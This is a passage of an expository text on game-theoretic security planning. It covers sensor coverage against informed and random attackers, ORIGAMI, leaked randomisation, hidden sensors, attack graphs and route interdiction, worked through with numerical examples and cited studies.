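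$$\max_{c,\,t}\; D_t(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_t(c)\ge A_i(c)\ \text{for all } i,\qquad \sum_i c_i\le m,\qquad 0\le c_i\le 1 .$$

The first constraint makes target $t$ a best response for the attacker. One way to solve the problem is to find, for each target, the defender's best coverage that makes attacking that target a best response, and then keep the best result. Each of these smaller problems is a linear program. If several targets tie for the attacker, the defender picks among them, as in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

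### Levelling the most attractive targets

Kiekintveld and colleagues found a much faster method for games in which covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They called it ORIGAMI, for "Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference". It is the levelling rule of Golany and colleagues with the attacker's payoffs in place of damage: the defender covers the most attractive target until it ties with the second, then both until they tie with the third, and so on until her sensors run out. Pushing target $i$ down to a level $x$ takes coverage of

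$$c_i=\frac{A_i^u-x}{A_i^u-A_i^c}.$$

Suppose three targets are worth 10, 6 and 2, and the defender has one perfect sensor. If an attack goes undetected, she loses the target's value and the attacker gains the same amount. If the sensor detects it, both get zero. To hold the attacker's expected gain from a target worth $v_i$ down to $x$, she must cover that target with probability $1-x/v_i$.

| Stage | Coverage | Attacker's expected payoff |
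|---|---|---|
| **No coverage** | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 6, 2 |
| **First target ties with second** | 0.4, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 2 |
| **Sensor used up** | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75, 3.75, 2 |

After the first tie she has 0.6 of a sensor left. Lowering both targets by 1 takes 1/10 + 1/6 = 4/15 of a sensor, so the remaining 0.6 lowers both by 2.25, from 6 to 3.75.

No other coverage vector gives the defender a better result. To improve her result at one of the tied targets, she would have to cover it more. Because the sensor's time is fully allocated, she would have to cover the other target less, and the attacker would then choose that one, leaving her worse off.

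The defender leaves the third target uncovered. An attack there is certain to succeed, but it is worth only 2 to the attacker, who can expect 3.75 at either of the other targets. If the defender moved the sensor to the third target one night in ten, his expected gain at the first two would rise to 4.125, and so would her loss. Covering the third target helps only once she can reduce his expected gain at the other two to 2, which takes about 1.47 sensors. Leaving it open assumes that the attacker always takes his best option, and one who makes mistakes will sometimes attack there.

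Shan and Zhuang find the same pattern in their data on 47 US urban areas. When protection is least effective, the best plan against an attacker who adapts funds only six areas. It covers 25 when protection is five times as effective and all 47 when it is a hundred times as effective. They note that Dresher stated a similar rule in 1961, the "no-soft-spot principle", under which defended targets should all be equally attractive and undefended ones no more attractive than those.

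Suppose the sensor catches only half the attacks at the first target but still catches all of them at the other two. If random events are equally likely at each target, the sensor should now be at the second, where it saves 6 per event compared with 5 at the first. Against an informed attacker, however, it should spend 91% of its time at the first target, up from 62.5%, because he still wants that target most and each night of weak coverage deters him less. The defender's loss rises to 5.45.

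A second sensor would then be mostly wasted. Even if the defender watches the first target every night, the attacker can still expect to gain 5 there. Covering the second target one night in six lowers the expected gain there to 5 as well, and using the other five-sixths of the sensor can't reduce the defender's loss any further. ORIGAMI therefore stops when the sensors run out or when some target in the tied group reaches full coverage.

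ORIGAMI can handle very large games because it never lists the possible placements. Kiekintveld and colleagues compared it with an earlier algorithm that did list them. The earlier algorithm took almost five minutes on games with 20 targets and five sensors, and ran out of memory on larger ones. ORIGAMI took seconds on games with 3,000 targets and 25 sensors, which allow roughly $10^{60}$ placements, and an hour and a half on a game with a million targets and 10,000 sensors.

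### Planning for the wrong attacker

In the three-target example, the defender could instead leave the sensor at the target worth 10, which is the best placement if random events are equally likely at all three targets. The table gives the defender's expected loss under each plan.

| Attacker | Sensor fixed on first target | Mixture (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Random, each target equally likely** | 2.67 | 3.17 |
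| **Knows the values, ignores the defence** | 0 | 3.75 |
| **Knows the values and the coverage** | 6 | 3.75 |

The defender loses 0.5 more than she had to if she uses the mixture and events are random, and 2.25 more if she keeps the sensor in one place and the attacker is informed.

The mixture compares worst with the fixed sensor in the middle row, where the attacker always heads for the most valuable target. He runs into the fixed sensor every time but gets past the mixture in 37.5% of attempts. A defender who is sure that she faces this attacker should not randomise. Otherwise, the fixed sensor beats the mixture only if the chance that he knows the coverage is below 62.5%. The mixture holds her loss to 3.75 whatever he knows about the odds, as long as he does not learn where the sensor is that night.

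Records of past attacks can mislead the defender if the attacker also randomises, as he would in a Nash equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows that, under mild conditions, he attacks each target in the tied group with a probability inversely proportional to what the defender gains by covering it. In the example, he attacks the first target 37.5% of the time and the second 62.5%, so the less valuable target is attacked more often. A planner who treated those frequencies as fixed would calculate that the sensor saves 3.75 at either target (10 × 0.375 or 6 × 0.625). She would conclude that it doesn't matter where the sensor goes and might leave it at the first. An attacker who noticed could then expect 6 from every attack on the second.

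### When some events are random and some deliberate

Let a share $w$ of events be random, equally likely at each of the three targets, and let an informed attacker cause the rest. The defender's expected loss per event is

$$w\cdot\tfrac13\sum_i v_i(1-c_i)\;+\;(1-w)\,\max_i v_i(1-c_i).$$

Shan and Zhuang minimise a sum of the same kind, with money in place of coverage.

Starting from the mixture, suppose she moves a small amount $\varepsilon$ of coverage from the second target to the first. Her loss from a random event falls by $(10-6)\varepsilon/3=4\varepsilon/3$. Her loss from a deliberate attack rises by $6\varepsilon$, because the attacker now goes to the second target. The move pays if

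$$\tfrac43\,w>6\,(1-w),\qquad\text{that is, if } w>\tfrac{9}{11}\approx 82\%.$$

Each step from the mixture toward the fixed sensor brings the same gains and losses, so if the first step helps, the defender should move all the way to the fixed sensor. The best placement therefore switches abruptly from one to the other when the share of accidents passes 9/11. Even if three events in four are accidents, the share is still below that threshold, and she should plan as if all of them were deliberate.

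The threshold depends on where the accidents happen. Suppose half of them hit the second target and a quarter hit each of the others. The second target is then the best fixed position by a small margin, since the sensor saves 3 per accident there and 2.5 at the first. Fixing it there hardly helps with accidents and exposes the most valuable target, so the mixture remains best until the random share passes 95%.

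With two perfect sensors, she can make the expected loss 1.30 at every target by covering the three targets with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.78 and 0.35. She has to choose the two positions jointly, since separate draws would sometimes send both sensors to the same target. She watches the first and second targets with probability 15/23, the first and third with probability 5/23, and the second and third with probability 3/23. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that such a lottery exists for any coverage probabilities whose sum does not exceed the number of sensors, provided that each sensor can watch any one target.

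She would fix the sensors on the two most valuable targets if she faced only random events. In between, a third plan is best. She keeps one sensor at the first target and uses the other to watch the second target three nights in four and the third target on the other nights.

| Random share of events | Best coverage | Loss from a random event | Loss from a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 39%** | 0.87, 0.78, 0.35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
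| **39% to 60%** | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| **Above 60%** | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

With two sensors, she now fixes both at a random share of 60% instead of 82%. Fixing them is less risky because the only target they leave open is worth 2.

In Shan and Zhuang's model the plan changes gradually as well, because each dollar spent on a city does less than the one before. In one illustration, an attacker who does not adapt is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. If the defender is certain to face this attacker, she splits her $675 million between the two cities and gives New York $400 million. If there is an even chance that the attacker adapts, she defends five cities and gives New York $323 million. The adaptive attacker then strikes one of the other three defended cities, where the remaining losses are larger than in New York or Chicago. If the chance that the attacker adapts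 is 80%, she defends six cities and gives New York $298 million.

Shan and Zhuang compared the two extreme plans and found the one for an adaptive attacker preferable unless the chance of a non-adaptive attacker exceeded a threshold. That threshold was at least 73% in their twelve main cases. It stayed above 58% when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. In the three-target example, the threshold is 82% with one sensor and 52% with two. So a planner can't assume that wrongly choosing the game-theoretic plan is the safer mistake without checking how much her fixed placement leaves exposed.

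### When the two players value targets differently

In the examples so far, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Suppose he also loses 5 if the sensor catches him, perhaps because he goes to prison, and that his loss is worth nothing to her. With one perfect sensor and coverage of 0.577, 0.423 and 0 across the three targets, he expects 1.35 from either of the first two. He attacks the third, which still gives him 2, and her loss falls from 3.75 to 2. Her sensor is no better than before, but the penalty makes each night of coverage deter him more.

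ORIGAMI goes slightly further, with coverage of 0.556, 0.395 and 0.049, which makes all three targets worth 1.66 to the attacker. If he breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks the third target, she loses 1.90, but if he attacks the first, she loses 4.44. Bulinski and colleagues proved that this instability is typical of randomised commitments. A cautious defender would forgo the last 0.10 reduction in her loss and keep the plan under which the attacker clearly prefers the third target.

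Suppose someone then offers her a free, perfect sensor that works only at the third target. If she installs it where the attacker can see it, he goes back to the first two targets and her loss rises from 2 to at least 3.46, so she should turn it down. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found this effect in a model of defensive spending, where the defender sometimes prefers to leave a location more vulnerable even though making it safer would cost nothing. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because her loss equals the attacker's payoff and extra coverage never raises his best payoff.

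Like the defender in Powell's model, ORIGAMI sets coverage from the attacker's payoffs alone. *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019), a classroom game, shows how far the resulting plan can be from protecting what the defender values most. She divides 100 units among four targets, and an attack on a target with $x$ units succeeds with probability $(100-x)/100$. In one version, the targets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to her, and the attacker gets the same score for any success. In the other, each target is worth 2.5 to her, but they are worth 4, 8, 12 and 16 to him. The following plans solve the two versions, and her losses are calculated assuming the attacker breaks ties in her favor.

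| Version | Best plan | Her loss | Her loss if she assumes he shares her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only her values differ** | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Only his values differ** | 0, 8, 38, 54 | 1.15 | 1.88 |

In the first version, the defender protects all four targets equally, although one is worth four times as much to her as another. She can make the attacker strictly prefer the target she values least by taking a fraction of a unit away from it. In the second version, she values all the targets equally but puts more than half the units on the one the attacker wants most. He still attacks that target, and fails more often than he succeeds.

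These plans work only if she is right about what he wants. If she splits the units equally in the first version and he shares her values, he attacks the target worth 4 and she loses 3. If she had planned from her own values, she would have lost at most 1.85, whatever his preferences were. So a defender who knows the attacker's values well should plan from them, and one who is mostly guessing has good reason to plan from her own.

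Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to know only his own payoffs and the coverage to choose his best target, while the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs to predict his choice. In practice she never knows them exactly, but she can list several types of attacker, give each a probability and minimise her average loss. An and Tambe describe a system that schedules road checkpoints this way for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. However, finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard, and Korzhyk and colleagues considered the exact methods available in 2011 practical only for small games.

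Uncertainty about the attacker's preferences also changes how attacks move between targets. A little extra coverage can send him from one target to another with certainty if the defender knows exactly what he wants, but it only changes the odds if she doesn't. Bier (2007), in an article also called *Choosing What to Protect*, finds that when the defender is uncertain in this way, each increase in protection at one location makes an attack elsewhere more likely. Managers who each protected only their own site would ignore the attacks they pushed onto their neighbours, which may be why the defender in Bier and colleagues' model does better when one authority allocates the resources for every site.

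## What the attacker knows about the defence

The coverage plans so far assume that the attacker knows how often the sensor watches each target, but not where it is on a given night. He may know more, perhaps because a guard tells him, or less, perhaps because he never looked. The table gives the defender's best plan in four cases for the three-target example, where the targets are worth 10, 6 and 2 and the defender has one perfect sensor.

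| What the attacker goes by | Best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Tonight's placement** | Sensor fixed on first target | 6 |
| **The odds** | First target 62.5% of the time, second 37.5% | 3.75 |
| **Uncertain beliefs, which send him to the first target half the time and the second otherwise** | Sensor fixed on first target | 3 |
| **Nothing, so he assumes the sensor is equally likely to be anywhere** | Sensor fixed on first target | 0 |

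The defender should randomise in only one of the four cases. In the last two, the attacker may reason carefully, but his choice does not depend on where the sensor actually is. The defender can therefore treat him as a random attacker, against whom randomising never helps.

To exploit this, the defender has to know roughly how the attacker's beliefs will affect his choice of target. If he goes to the first target more than 37.5% of the time, a sensor fixed there beats the mixture. If he goes there less often, a sensor fixed at the second target beats it. A defender who guesses wrong can lose up to 10, whereas the mixture loses 3.75 whichever target he prefers.

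### A draw that leaks

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* that randomising also fails if the attacker can see the result of the draw. Each night he responds to the placement in force as he would if he knew the defender used it every night, so her loss is the same as it would be under that fixed placement. Her expected loss from randomising is an average of these losses, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Some fixed placement therefore always does at least as well as randomising, provided that the attacker breaks ties the same way in both cases.

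In the three-target example, an attacker who sees the sensor at the first target attacks the second and gains 6. If he sees it at the second, he attacks the first and gains 10. Under the mixture, the defender's expected loss is

$$0.625\times 6+0.375\times 10=7.5,$$

which is twice what she loses when the draw stays hidden, and more than the 6 she would lose by leaving the sensor at the first target.

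If the attacker learns the result of the draw on a fraction $\ell$ of nights, the mixture loses $3.75(1+\ell)$ on average. It beats the fixed sensor as long as $\ell$ is below 60%. Above 60%, the defender should stop randomising, because no odds between those of the mixture and the fixed sensor do better than both.

If the sensor follows a predictable routine, an attacker can learn its location without an informer. Suppose the sensor alternates nightly between the first and second targets. Each target has 50% coverage, which would hold the loss to 5 if the sensor's location were drawn independently each night. But an attacker who notices the pattern knows where the sensor will be tomorrow and can attack the other target. He gains 6 or 10 depending on the night, so the average loss is 8.

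### Learning the odds by watching

An attacker without inside information must estimate from observation how likely the sensor is to be at each target. Suppose he knows that it moves unpredictably between the first two targets. He counts the nights it spends at each, adds one to both counts to avoid reading too much into a small sample, and uses each target's share of the total as his estimate. He attacks the second target if his estimate for the first exceeds 62.5%, and otherwise attacks the first.

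If the attacker never watches the defence, his estimate is 50% and he attacks the first target. A defender who knows this can leave the sensor at that target and lose nothing.

If he watches for one night, he attacks whichever of the two targets had no sensor. With the sensor at the first target with probability $c$, drawn afresh each night, the expected loss is

$$c\times 6c+(1-c)\times 10(1-c).$$

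This is smallest at $c=0.625$, where it equals 3.75. So one night of watching does him as much good as knowing the odds exactly.

Watching for three nights helps the attacker less. He switches to the second target only if he saw the sensor at the first on all three nights, because two sightings out of three lead him to estimate the first target's coverage at 60%, which is too low for him to switch. If the defender raises coverage of the first target to 75%, he sees the sensor there on all three nights 42% of the time and attacks the second target, for an expected loss of 4.5. The rest of the time he attacks the first, for an expected loss of 2.5. The average expected loss is about 3.34.

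This reduces her loss by 0.41 compared with the mixture, but only if she is right about how long he watched and how he draws conclusions. If he knows the odds, he attacks the second target every time and she loses 4.5, which is 0.75 more than under the mixture. Exploiting his short surveillance is therefore better than the mixture only if the chance that he knows the odds is below about 35%.

### Not knowing whether he is watching

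An attacker who can't observe the defender's strategy may still work out how likely each sensor placement is by thinking through the defender's problem. The usual prediction is then a Nash equilibrium instead of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, so a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can observe her strategy seems to need two different plans.

In a zero-sum game the defender needs only one plan, whether or not the attacker can observe it, because committing first neither helps nor hurts her. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that one plan is also enough in many security games that are not zero-sum.

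The first step identifies the defender's Nash strategies. Suppose the attacker strikes target $i$ with probability $a_i$, and covering it improves her payoff from an attack there by $\Delta^D_i$ and lowers his by $\Delta^A_i$. A unit of coverage at target $i$ is then worth $a_i\Delta^D_i$ to her. In a zero-sum game where she cares only about reducing his payoff, it would be worth $a_i\Delta^A_i$. Replacing his attack probabilities with new ones proportional to

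$$a_i\,\frac{\Delta^D_i}{\Delta^A_i}$$

turns the first problem into the second, without changing which targets he attacks. Her Nash strategies in the two games are therefore the same. They are the plans that minimise the attacker's best payoff, whatever her own payoffs are. If there are several equilibria, she doesn't have to guess which one he has in mind, because any of her equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of his.

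The second step needs an extra condition, that every subset of a feasible schedule is also feasible, so a sensor that can watch a group of targets can also watch just some of them. Suppose the defender's best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum payoff from the first step. The defender could instead start from a plan that achieves the minimum, then remove coverage from the targets that were his favourites under the commitment until they are only just his favourites again. Those targets would still have more coverage than under the commitment, so she would do better wherever he struck, and the commitment could not have been her best. Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is therefore also a Nash strategy.

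In the earlier variant, where the attacker loses 5 if the sensor catches him, the defender's best coverage of the three targets is 0.556, 0.395 and 0.049 whether or not he can see these odds. If he sees them and breaks ties in her favour, he attacks the third target and she loses 1.90. If he doesn't see them, in equilibrium he attacks the three targets 13%, 22% and 65% of the time and she loses 2.61, so she does better when he sees the odds.

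Korzhyk and colleagues also show how the result fails without the condition on schedules. In their example, one sensor can watch either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Defender, if covering | Defender, if not | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| **Target 2** | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Targets 3 and 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If her sensor covers targets 1 and 2 half the time, each is worth 3.5 to him, he attacks target 1, and she gets 9.5. Covering them more often would make target 2 the better choice for him. The sensor spends the other half of the time on targets 3 and 4, which he will never attack. If he doesn't observe her plan, she has no reason to cover those targets, so she keeps the sensor on targets 1 and 2 all the time. He expects this and attacks target 2, and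 she gets −2.

If the sensor could also watch target 2 alone, the defender could watch both targets two nights in three and only target 2 on the third. This plan would give her a payoff of 9.67 and would be both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy.

Airport road checkpoints meet the condition because each covers one place. Air marshals do not, since they have to fly complete tours. To see how much this matters, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When each sensor had to watch a fixed group of two or three targets, fewer than 6% of games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not also a Nash strategy. They found no such games when there were more groups to choose from.

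They also model the defender's uncertainty about whether she is being watched. The attacker sees the odds of each sensor placement with some probability, and otherwise sees nothing. If her best commitment is also a Nash strategy, it is part of an equilibrium of this larger game whatever that probability is. She can't gain by changing it if he is watching, because it is her best commitment, or if he isn't, because it is a best response to his equilibrium attack. So a defender who meets the condition on schedules does not have to estimate the chance that someone is watching her. This assumes that an attacker who sees nothing reasons his way to an equilibrium. If he simply attacks the most valuable target, she would still do better to fix her sensor there.

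### Several attacks at once

The two plans can differ sharply if the attacker can strike more than one target, even when each sensor watches a single place. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender has one sensor and the attacker strikes two of three targets. The defender loses 11 from an undetected attack on the first target and 10 from a detected one. At either of the other targets, she loses 3 if the attack is undetected and nothing if it is detected. The attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack on the first target and 2 from one on either of the others. If he is detected, he gains 1 at the first target and nothing at the others.

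If the attacker is watching, the defender covers the first target two-thirds of the time to deter him from attacking it, and divides the rest of her coverage equally between the other two. He is then indifferent among all three targets. She loses 5 if he attacks the second or third, and she can make him strictly prefer those two by covering the first target slightly more.

If the attacker does not observe the defender's coverage, it cannot deter him. A sensor at the first target reduces the defender's loss by only 1 per attack, compared with 3 at the other targets, so in equilibrium she leaves the first target uncovered. The attacker always attacks it, along with one of the others chosen at random, and the defender loses 12.5.

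A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching does better with the deterrent plan if the chance that he is exceeds about 4%. If he is not watching and attacks as in the Nash equilibrium, she loses 12.83 with the deterrent plan, 0.33 more than with the Nash plan. If he is watching, she loses 5 with the deterrent plan and 12.5 with the Nash plan.

Lin and colleagues prove that if the defender's payoffs are a fixed negative multiple of the attacker's at every target, her Nash and Stackelberg payoffs are equal, however many targets he attacks. Without that assumption, they show that her best commitment still gives her at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium, provided he breaks ties in her favour.

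Leaving the least valuable targets unguarded is also risky when an attacker can attack several targets. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari (2026) find this in *Where to Hide the Traps*, which concerns quantum computing. A client who rents a remote machine hides test positions in a calculation to catch a dishonest operator. The best plan against tampering at one position leaves the least important positions untested, so an operator who tampers with all of them at once can ruin the result without any risk of detection.

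The same thing happens if the three-target example has five targets worth 2 each, instead of just one such target. The mixture covers none of them, so an attacker who can hit all five gains 10, compared with the 3.75 he could get from a single target. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari recommend placing tests in proportion to the damage that tampering could do at each position. If detecting any part of an attack stops all of it, proportional coverage would limit his best expected gain to about 6.5. Golany and colleagues found that proportional allocation is not the best defence against either random events or a single deliberate attack, but it does better when small losses can add up.

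### Commitments that rest on a tie

A defender can usually avoid relying on favourable tie-breaking by changing her odds slightly. Bulinski and colleagues cite von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that in almost all games the leader can get as close as she likes to the strong Stackelberg payoff, even if the follower breaks every tie against her. But Bulinski and colleagues proved that the best commitment itself is typically unstable if it involves randomising.

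Within the set of odds for which the attacker's best response is to attack target 1, the defender's payoff changes at a constant rate as she shifts probability from one placement to another, so she does best at a corner of the set. Some corners are fixed placements, and at the others a second target is equally attractive to the attacker. Unless the payoffs happen to match exactly, an attack on that second target gives the defender a different payoff. It can't be higher, or she would have counted on that attack instead. So it is lower, and the commitment is unstable because she loses if the attacker switches targets.

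Bulinski and colleagues prove that if both players' payoffs are random, a best commitment to a fixed placement is almost always stable. They also show that if the leader's payoffs are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, then for large $W$ the probability that her best commitment involves randomising and that a tie broken against her lowers her payoff by at most $\Delta$ is no more than a constant times $\Delta/W$.

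This does not prove that the loss is usually large, or that randomising is a mistake. The payoffs in a security game are also less varied than the theorem assumes, since an undetected attack on target 1 does the same damage wherever the sensors are. But the argument about corners relies only on the constant rates of change, so there is good reason to expect the same fragility in security games that are far from zero-sum.

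A defender can buy protection by staying away from the corner. In the earlier two-target case, she gets $10c$ if the attacker prefers target 1, which he does when its coverage $c$ is below 1/2. Target 1 is then worth $2-4c$ more to him than target 2. If she wants that margin to be $m$, she sets $c=\tfrac12-\tfrac m4$ and gets

$$5-2.5\,m.$$

A margin of 0.4, for example, costs her 1.

The defender needs some margin if the attacker learns the odds by watching. If his estimate of $c$ could be off by 0.05 in either direction, coverage of 0.49 might look like 0.54 and send him to target 2, giving her a payoff of −4.9. Coverage just below 0.45 is safe and still gives her almost 4.5. In the zero-sum three-target example, misjudging the odds can't help him, because the mixture holds his expected gain to 3.75 whichever target he attacks. Poor surveillance is therefore a danger mainly to a defender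 whose plan depends on the attacker reading it correctly.

### False beliefs and fixed placements

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, compare what different levels of knowledge are worth to an intruder in a computer network. They represent the network as an attack graph, a map of the steps that lead from one part of a system to another. The defender protects a few nodes and returns at random times to intervene. The attacker succeeds if he reaches a critical node before she returns without passing through a protected one. If he makes $\lambda$ moves per unit of time on average and she returns at rate $\lambda_D$, he has time for at least $n$ steps with probability

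$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_D}\right)^{n}.$$

Kouam and Rass consider three cases, which differ in what the attacker knows about the defender's placement. In the first, he sees it. In the second, he has beliefs about it that the defender cannot observe, but she knows the distribution of those beliefs and may have shaped it by planting misleading clues. In the third, he knows nothing and treats every placement as equally likely. Kouam and Rass allow the defender only fixed placements, arguing that network administrators need clear instructions and that randomised placements are often hard to carry out.

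Within these three regimes, that restriction does not hurt the defender. Randomising is useless against an attacker who sees the placement in force, and an attacker whose beliefs have no connection to the real placement is a random attacker. But the restriction leaves out the attacker who knows only the probability of each placement, the only one against whom randomising would help her.

In the six-node example, the attacker starts at A and wants to reach T. He can take a short path through B or through C, either of which gives him enough time to succeed with probability 0.80. A longer path through D and E gives him enough time with probability 0.35. The defender can protect one of these four intermediate nodes. If the attacker sees which one she protects, he can take a short path that avoids it, so he succeeds with probability 0.80 whatever she chooses.

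In the belief-based version, the attacker thinks each node has a 25% chance of being protected, so he estimates a 60% chance of success on each short path and about 20% on the long one. Kouam and Rass assume that he takes the path through B. He fails if the defender has protected B and succeeds with probability 0.80 if she has protected another node. His average probability of success over the four placements is 0.60, which Kouam and Rass report as a 25% improvement on the first regime.

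That average describes a defender who picks a node without considering the attacker's beliefs. If she knew he would go through B, she could protect B and stop him every time. If she thought he was equally likely to go through B or C, protecting either would limit his chance of success to 0.40. Kouam and Rass also intend the attacker in their example to choose B, but they have him believe that B is slightly more likely than C to be protected, which should send him through C. Swapping the two labels fixes the error.

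Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between protecting B and C, and the attacker knows this. Either short path then gives him 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, and the long path gives him 0.35. No other odds would reduce his best result below 0.40, because protecting any node more often leaves B or C unprotected more often. The coin toss therefore achieves against an informed attacker what the belief-based defence achieves only when his beliefs are wrong. If he sees how the coin lands, however, he can take the unprotected short path and get 0.80.

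Kouam and Rass also ran all three regimes on attack graphs of two industrial robots and a deliberately vulnerable test network. They let the attacker move twice as fast as the defender returns, so he has a 44% chance of completing a two-step path and a 13% chance of completing a five-step path. The graph of one robot, the MiR100, has 16 nodes and few alternative paths, and one node lies on many of its paths. The best placement on this graph was the same in all three regimes. With five protected nodes, the attacker's chance of success was 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender protected the shortest paths.

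The test network, Unguard, has 33 nodes and several largely separate ways in, and the three regimes led to different placements there. The best placements cut the attacker's chance of success from about 0.375 with one protected node to 0.09 with five, while the shortest-path rule left it at 0.275. Comparing the two networks suggests checking whether every good path passes through the same few places. If so, a planner can protect those places without finding out what the attacker knows, but if the attacker has other routes, his knowledge matters.

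### Hidden sensors beside visible ones

A defender can also keep some sensors secret and leave the rest in view. In *Synthesis of Proactive Sensor Placement In Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2022) study a network with visible intrusion detectors and stealthy sensors. A stealthy sensor might be a fake weakness that reports anyone who tries to exploit it. The attacker knows where the visible detectors are and plans around them, unaware of the stealthy ones.

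Li and colleagues first place the visible detectors where they work best against an attacker who tries to evade them. They then calculate the route he will take and put the stealthy sensors where they are most likely to catch him on it.

In the three-target example with two perfect sensors, this method puts the visible sensor on the first target. The attacker therefore chooses the second target, where the hidden sensor detects him. The table compares this plan with the alternatives.

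| Sensors | What the attacker knows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Both fixed and visible** | Both positions | 2 |
| **One visible at the first target, one drawn between the other two** | The visible position and the odds | 1.50 |
| **Both drawn each night** | The odds | 1.30 |
| **One visible at the first target, one hidden at the second** | The visible position only | 0 |

The last plan is the best of the four only if the attacker doesn't know about the hidden sensor. If he does, he attacks the third target and the defender loses 2. If the chance that he knows exceeds about 65%, the defender would do better to choose both sensor positions at random each night.

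Li and colleagues describe their two-step method as approximate, and its plan can be much worse than the best one when the hidden sensor does not work everywhere. Suppose it works only at the first and third targets. The first step still puts the visible sensor on the first target, so the attacker goes to the second, where the hidden sensor does not work, and the defender loses 6. If she instead puts the visible sensor on the second target and the hidden one on the first, he goes to the first and she catches him. A planner with both kinds of sensor should choose their positions together, because the visible one can steer the attacker toward the hidden one.

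## An attacker who chooses a route

A sensor in a corridor or on a road can detect an attacker on his way to a target, but only if he passes it. The attacker now chooses a route as well as a target, and the defender chooses which links between places to watch. In Kouam and Rass's six-node network, the attacker had three paths, few enough to compare by hand. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* that a network of 20 junctions with a road between every pair has about $6.6\times10^{18}$ paths without loops.

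### The best route past visible sensors

The usual model is a graph. Its points are entrances, junctions and targets, and its links are the corridors or roads between them. A sensor on link $e$ detects a passing attacker with probability $p_e$, which is zero if the link has no sensor. If the sensors work independently, his chances of getting past them multiply. The non-detection probability of route $r$ is

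$$q_r=\prod_{e\in r}(1-p_e).$$

Every factor is at most 1, so a loop can never help him.

Logarithms turn the search for the largest product into a search for the shortest path. Give each link the length

$$w_e=-\ln(1-p_e).$$

The length of a whole route is then $-\ln q_r$, so the shortest route has the highest non-detection probability. Lin and colleagues find it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. The algorithm records the shortest distance found so far from the entrance to each junction. It repeatedly takes the nearest junction whose distance is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through this junction shortens the route to its neighbours. The distance is final because no link has a negative length, so a detour through a more distant junction cannot be shorter. A perfect sensor makes its link infinitely long, so the algorithm leaves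 that link out. If there are several entrances, one run can cover them all by starting from an imaginary point joined to each entrance by a link of length zero.

Suppose a building has two ways in. One passes two sensors that each detect the attacker half the time, and the other passes a single sensor that detects him 60% of the time.

| Route | Non-detection probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Two sensors at 0.5** | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 |
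| **One sensor at 0.6** | 0.40 | 0.92 |

If both routes lead to the same target, the attacker takes the one with the single sensor, even though that sensor is the best in the building. If the two-sensor route leads to a target worth 10 and the other to a target worth 5, he expects 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 from the first and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 from the second, so he takes the better-guarded route. He would do so whenever its target was worth more than 1.6 times as much as the other.

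The defender gains nothing by improving the single sensor, because the attacker is taking the other route. Raising one of the two sensors on that route from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts his expected gain there to 2.0. The routes are then tied, so she has to improve both together, as she had to cover tied targets together when he chose only a target.

Multiplying the miss probabilities is correct only if the sensors fail independently. If the same fault disables both sensors on the two-sensor route, the attacker's chance of going undetected there is 0.5 instead of 0.25. That route would then be better for him even if both routes led to the same target.

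### Busy links and narrow places

The problem is simpler when intruders follow fixed traffic shares. Suppose a share $f_r$ of them uses route $r$, and a single sensor on link $e$ catches a fraction $p_e$ of those who pass it. With identical sensors and a single target, the defender should put her sensor on the busiest link and leave it there.

Suppose intruders can reach a vault through three doors. The first two open into a hall, and one corridor leads from the hall to the vault. The third opens onto a back stair that leads to the vault. In the past, 30% of intruders used the first door, 30% the second and 40% the third, so the corridor was the busiest link, with 60% of the traffic. The table compares three plans for placing one perfect sensor.

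| Plan | Detects a random attacker | Detects an attacker who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in the corridor** | 60% | 0% |
| **Each door one night in three** | 33% | 33% |
| **Corridor half the time, stair the other half** | 50% | 50% |

An attacker who knows that the sensor is always in the corridor takes the stair. Randomising the sensor's position over the doors helps, but randomising it over the corridor and the stair works better because there are only two links to watch. The fixed sensor is better than this second plan only if more than five in six intruders still choose their routes according to the old shares.

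The corridor and the stair form a minimum cut, the smallest set of links that every route has to cross. Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* uses minimum cuts to plan inspections against drug traffickers who move goods by river, road and air in Latin America and the Caribbean. If the minimum cut has $k$ links, a defender with one perfect inspector should send him to each of those links with probability $1/k$. He then catches the evader with probability $1/k$.

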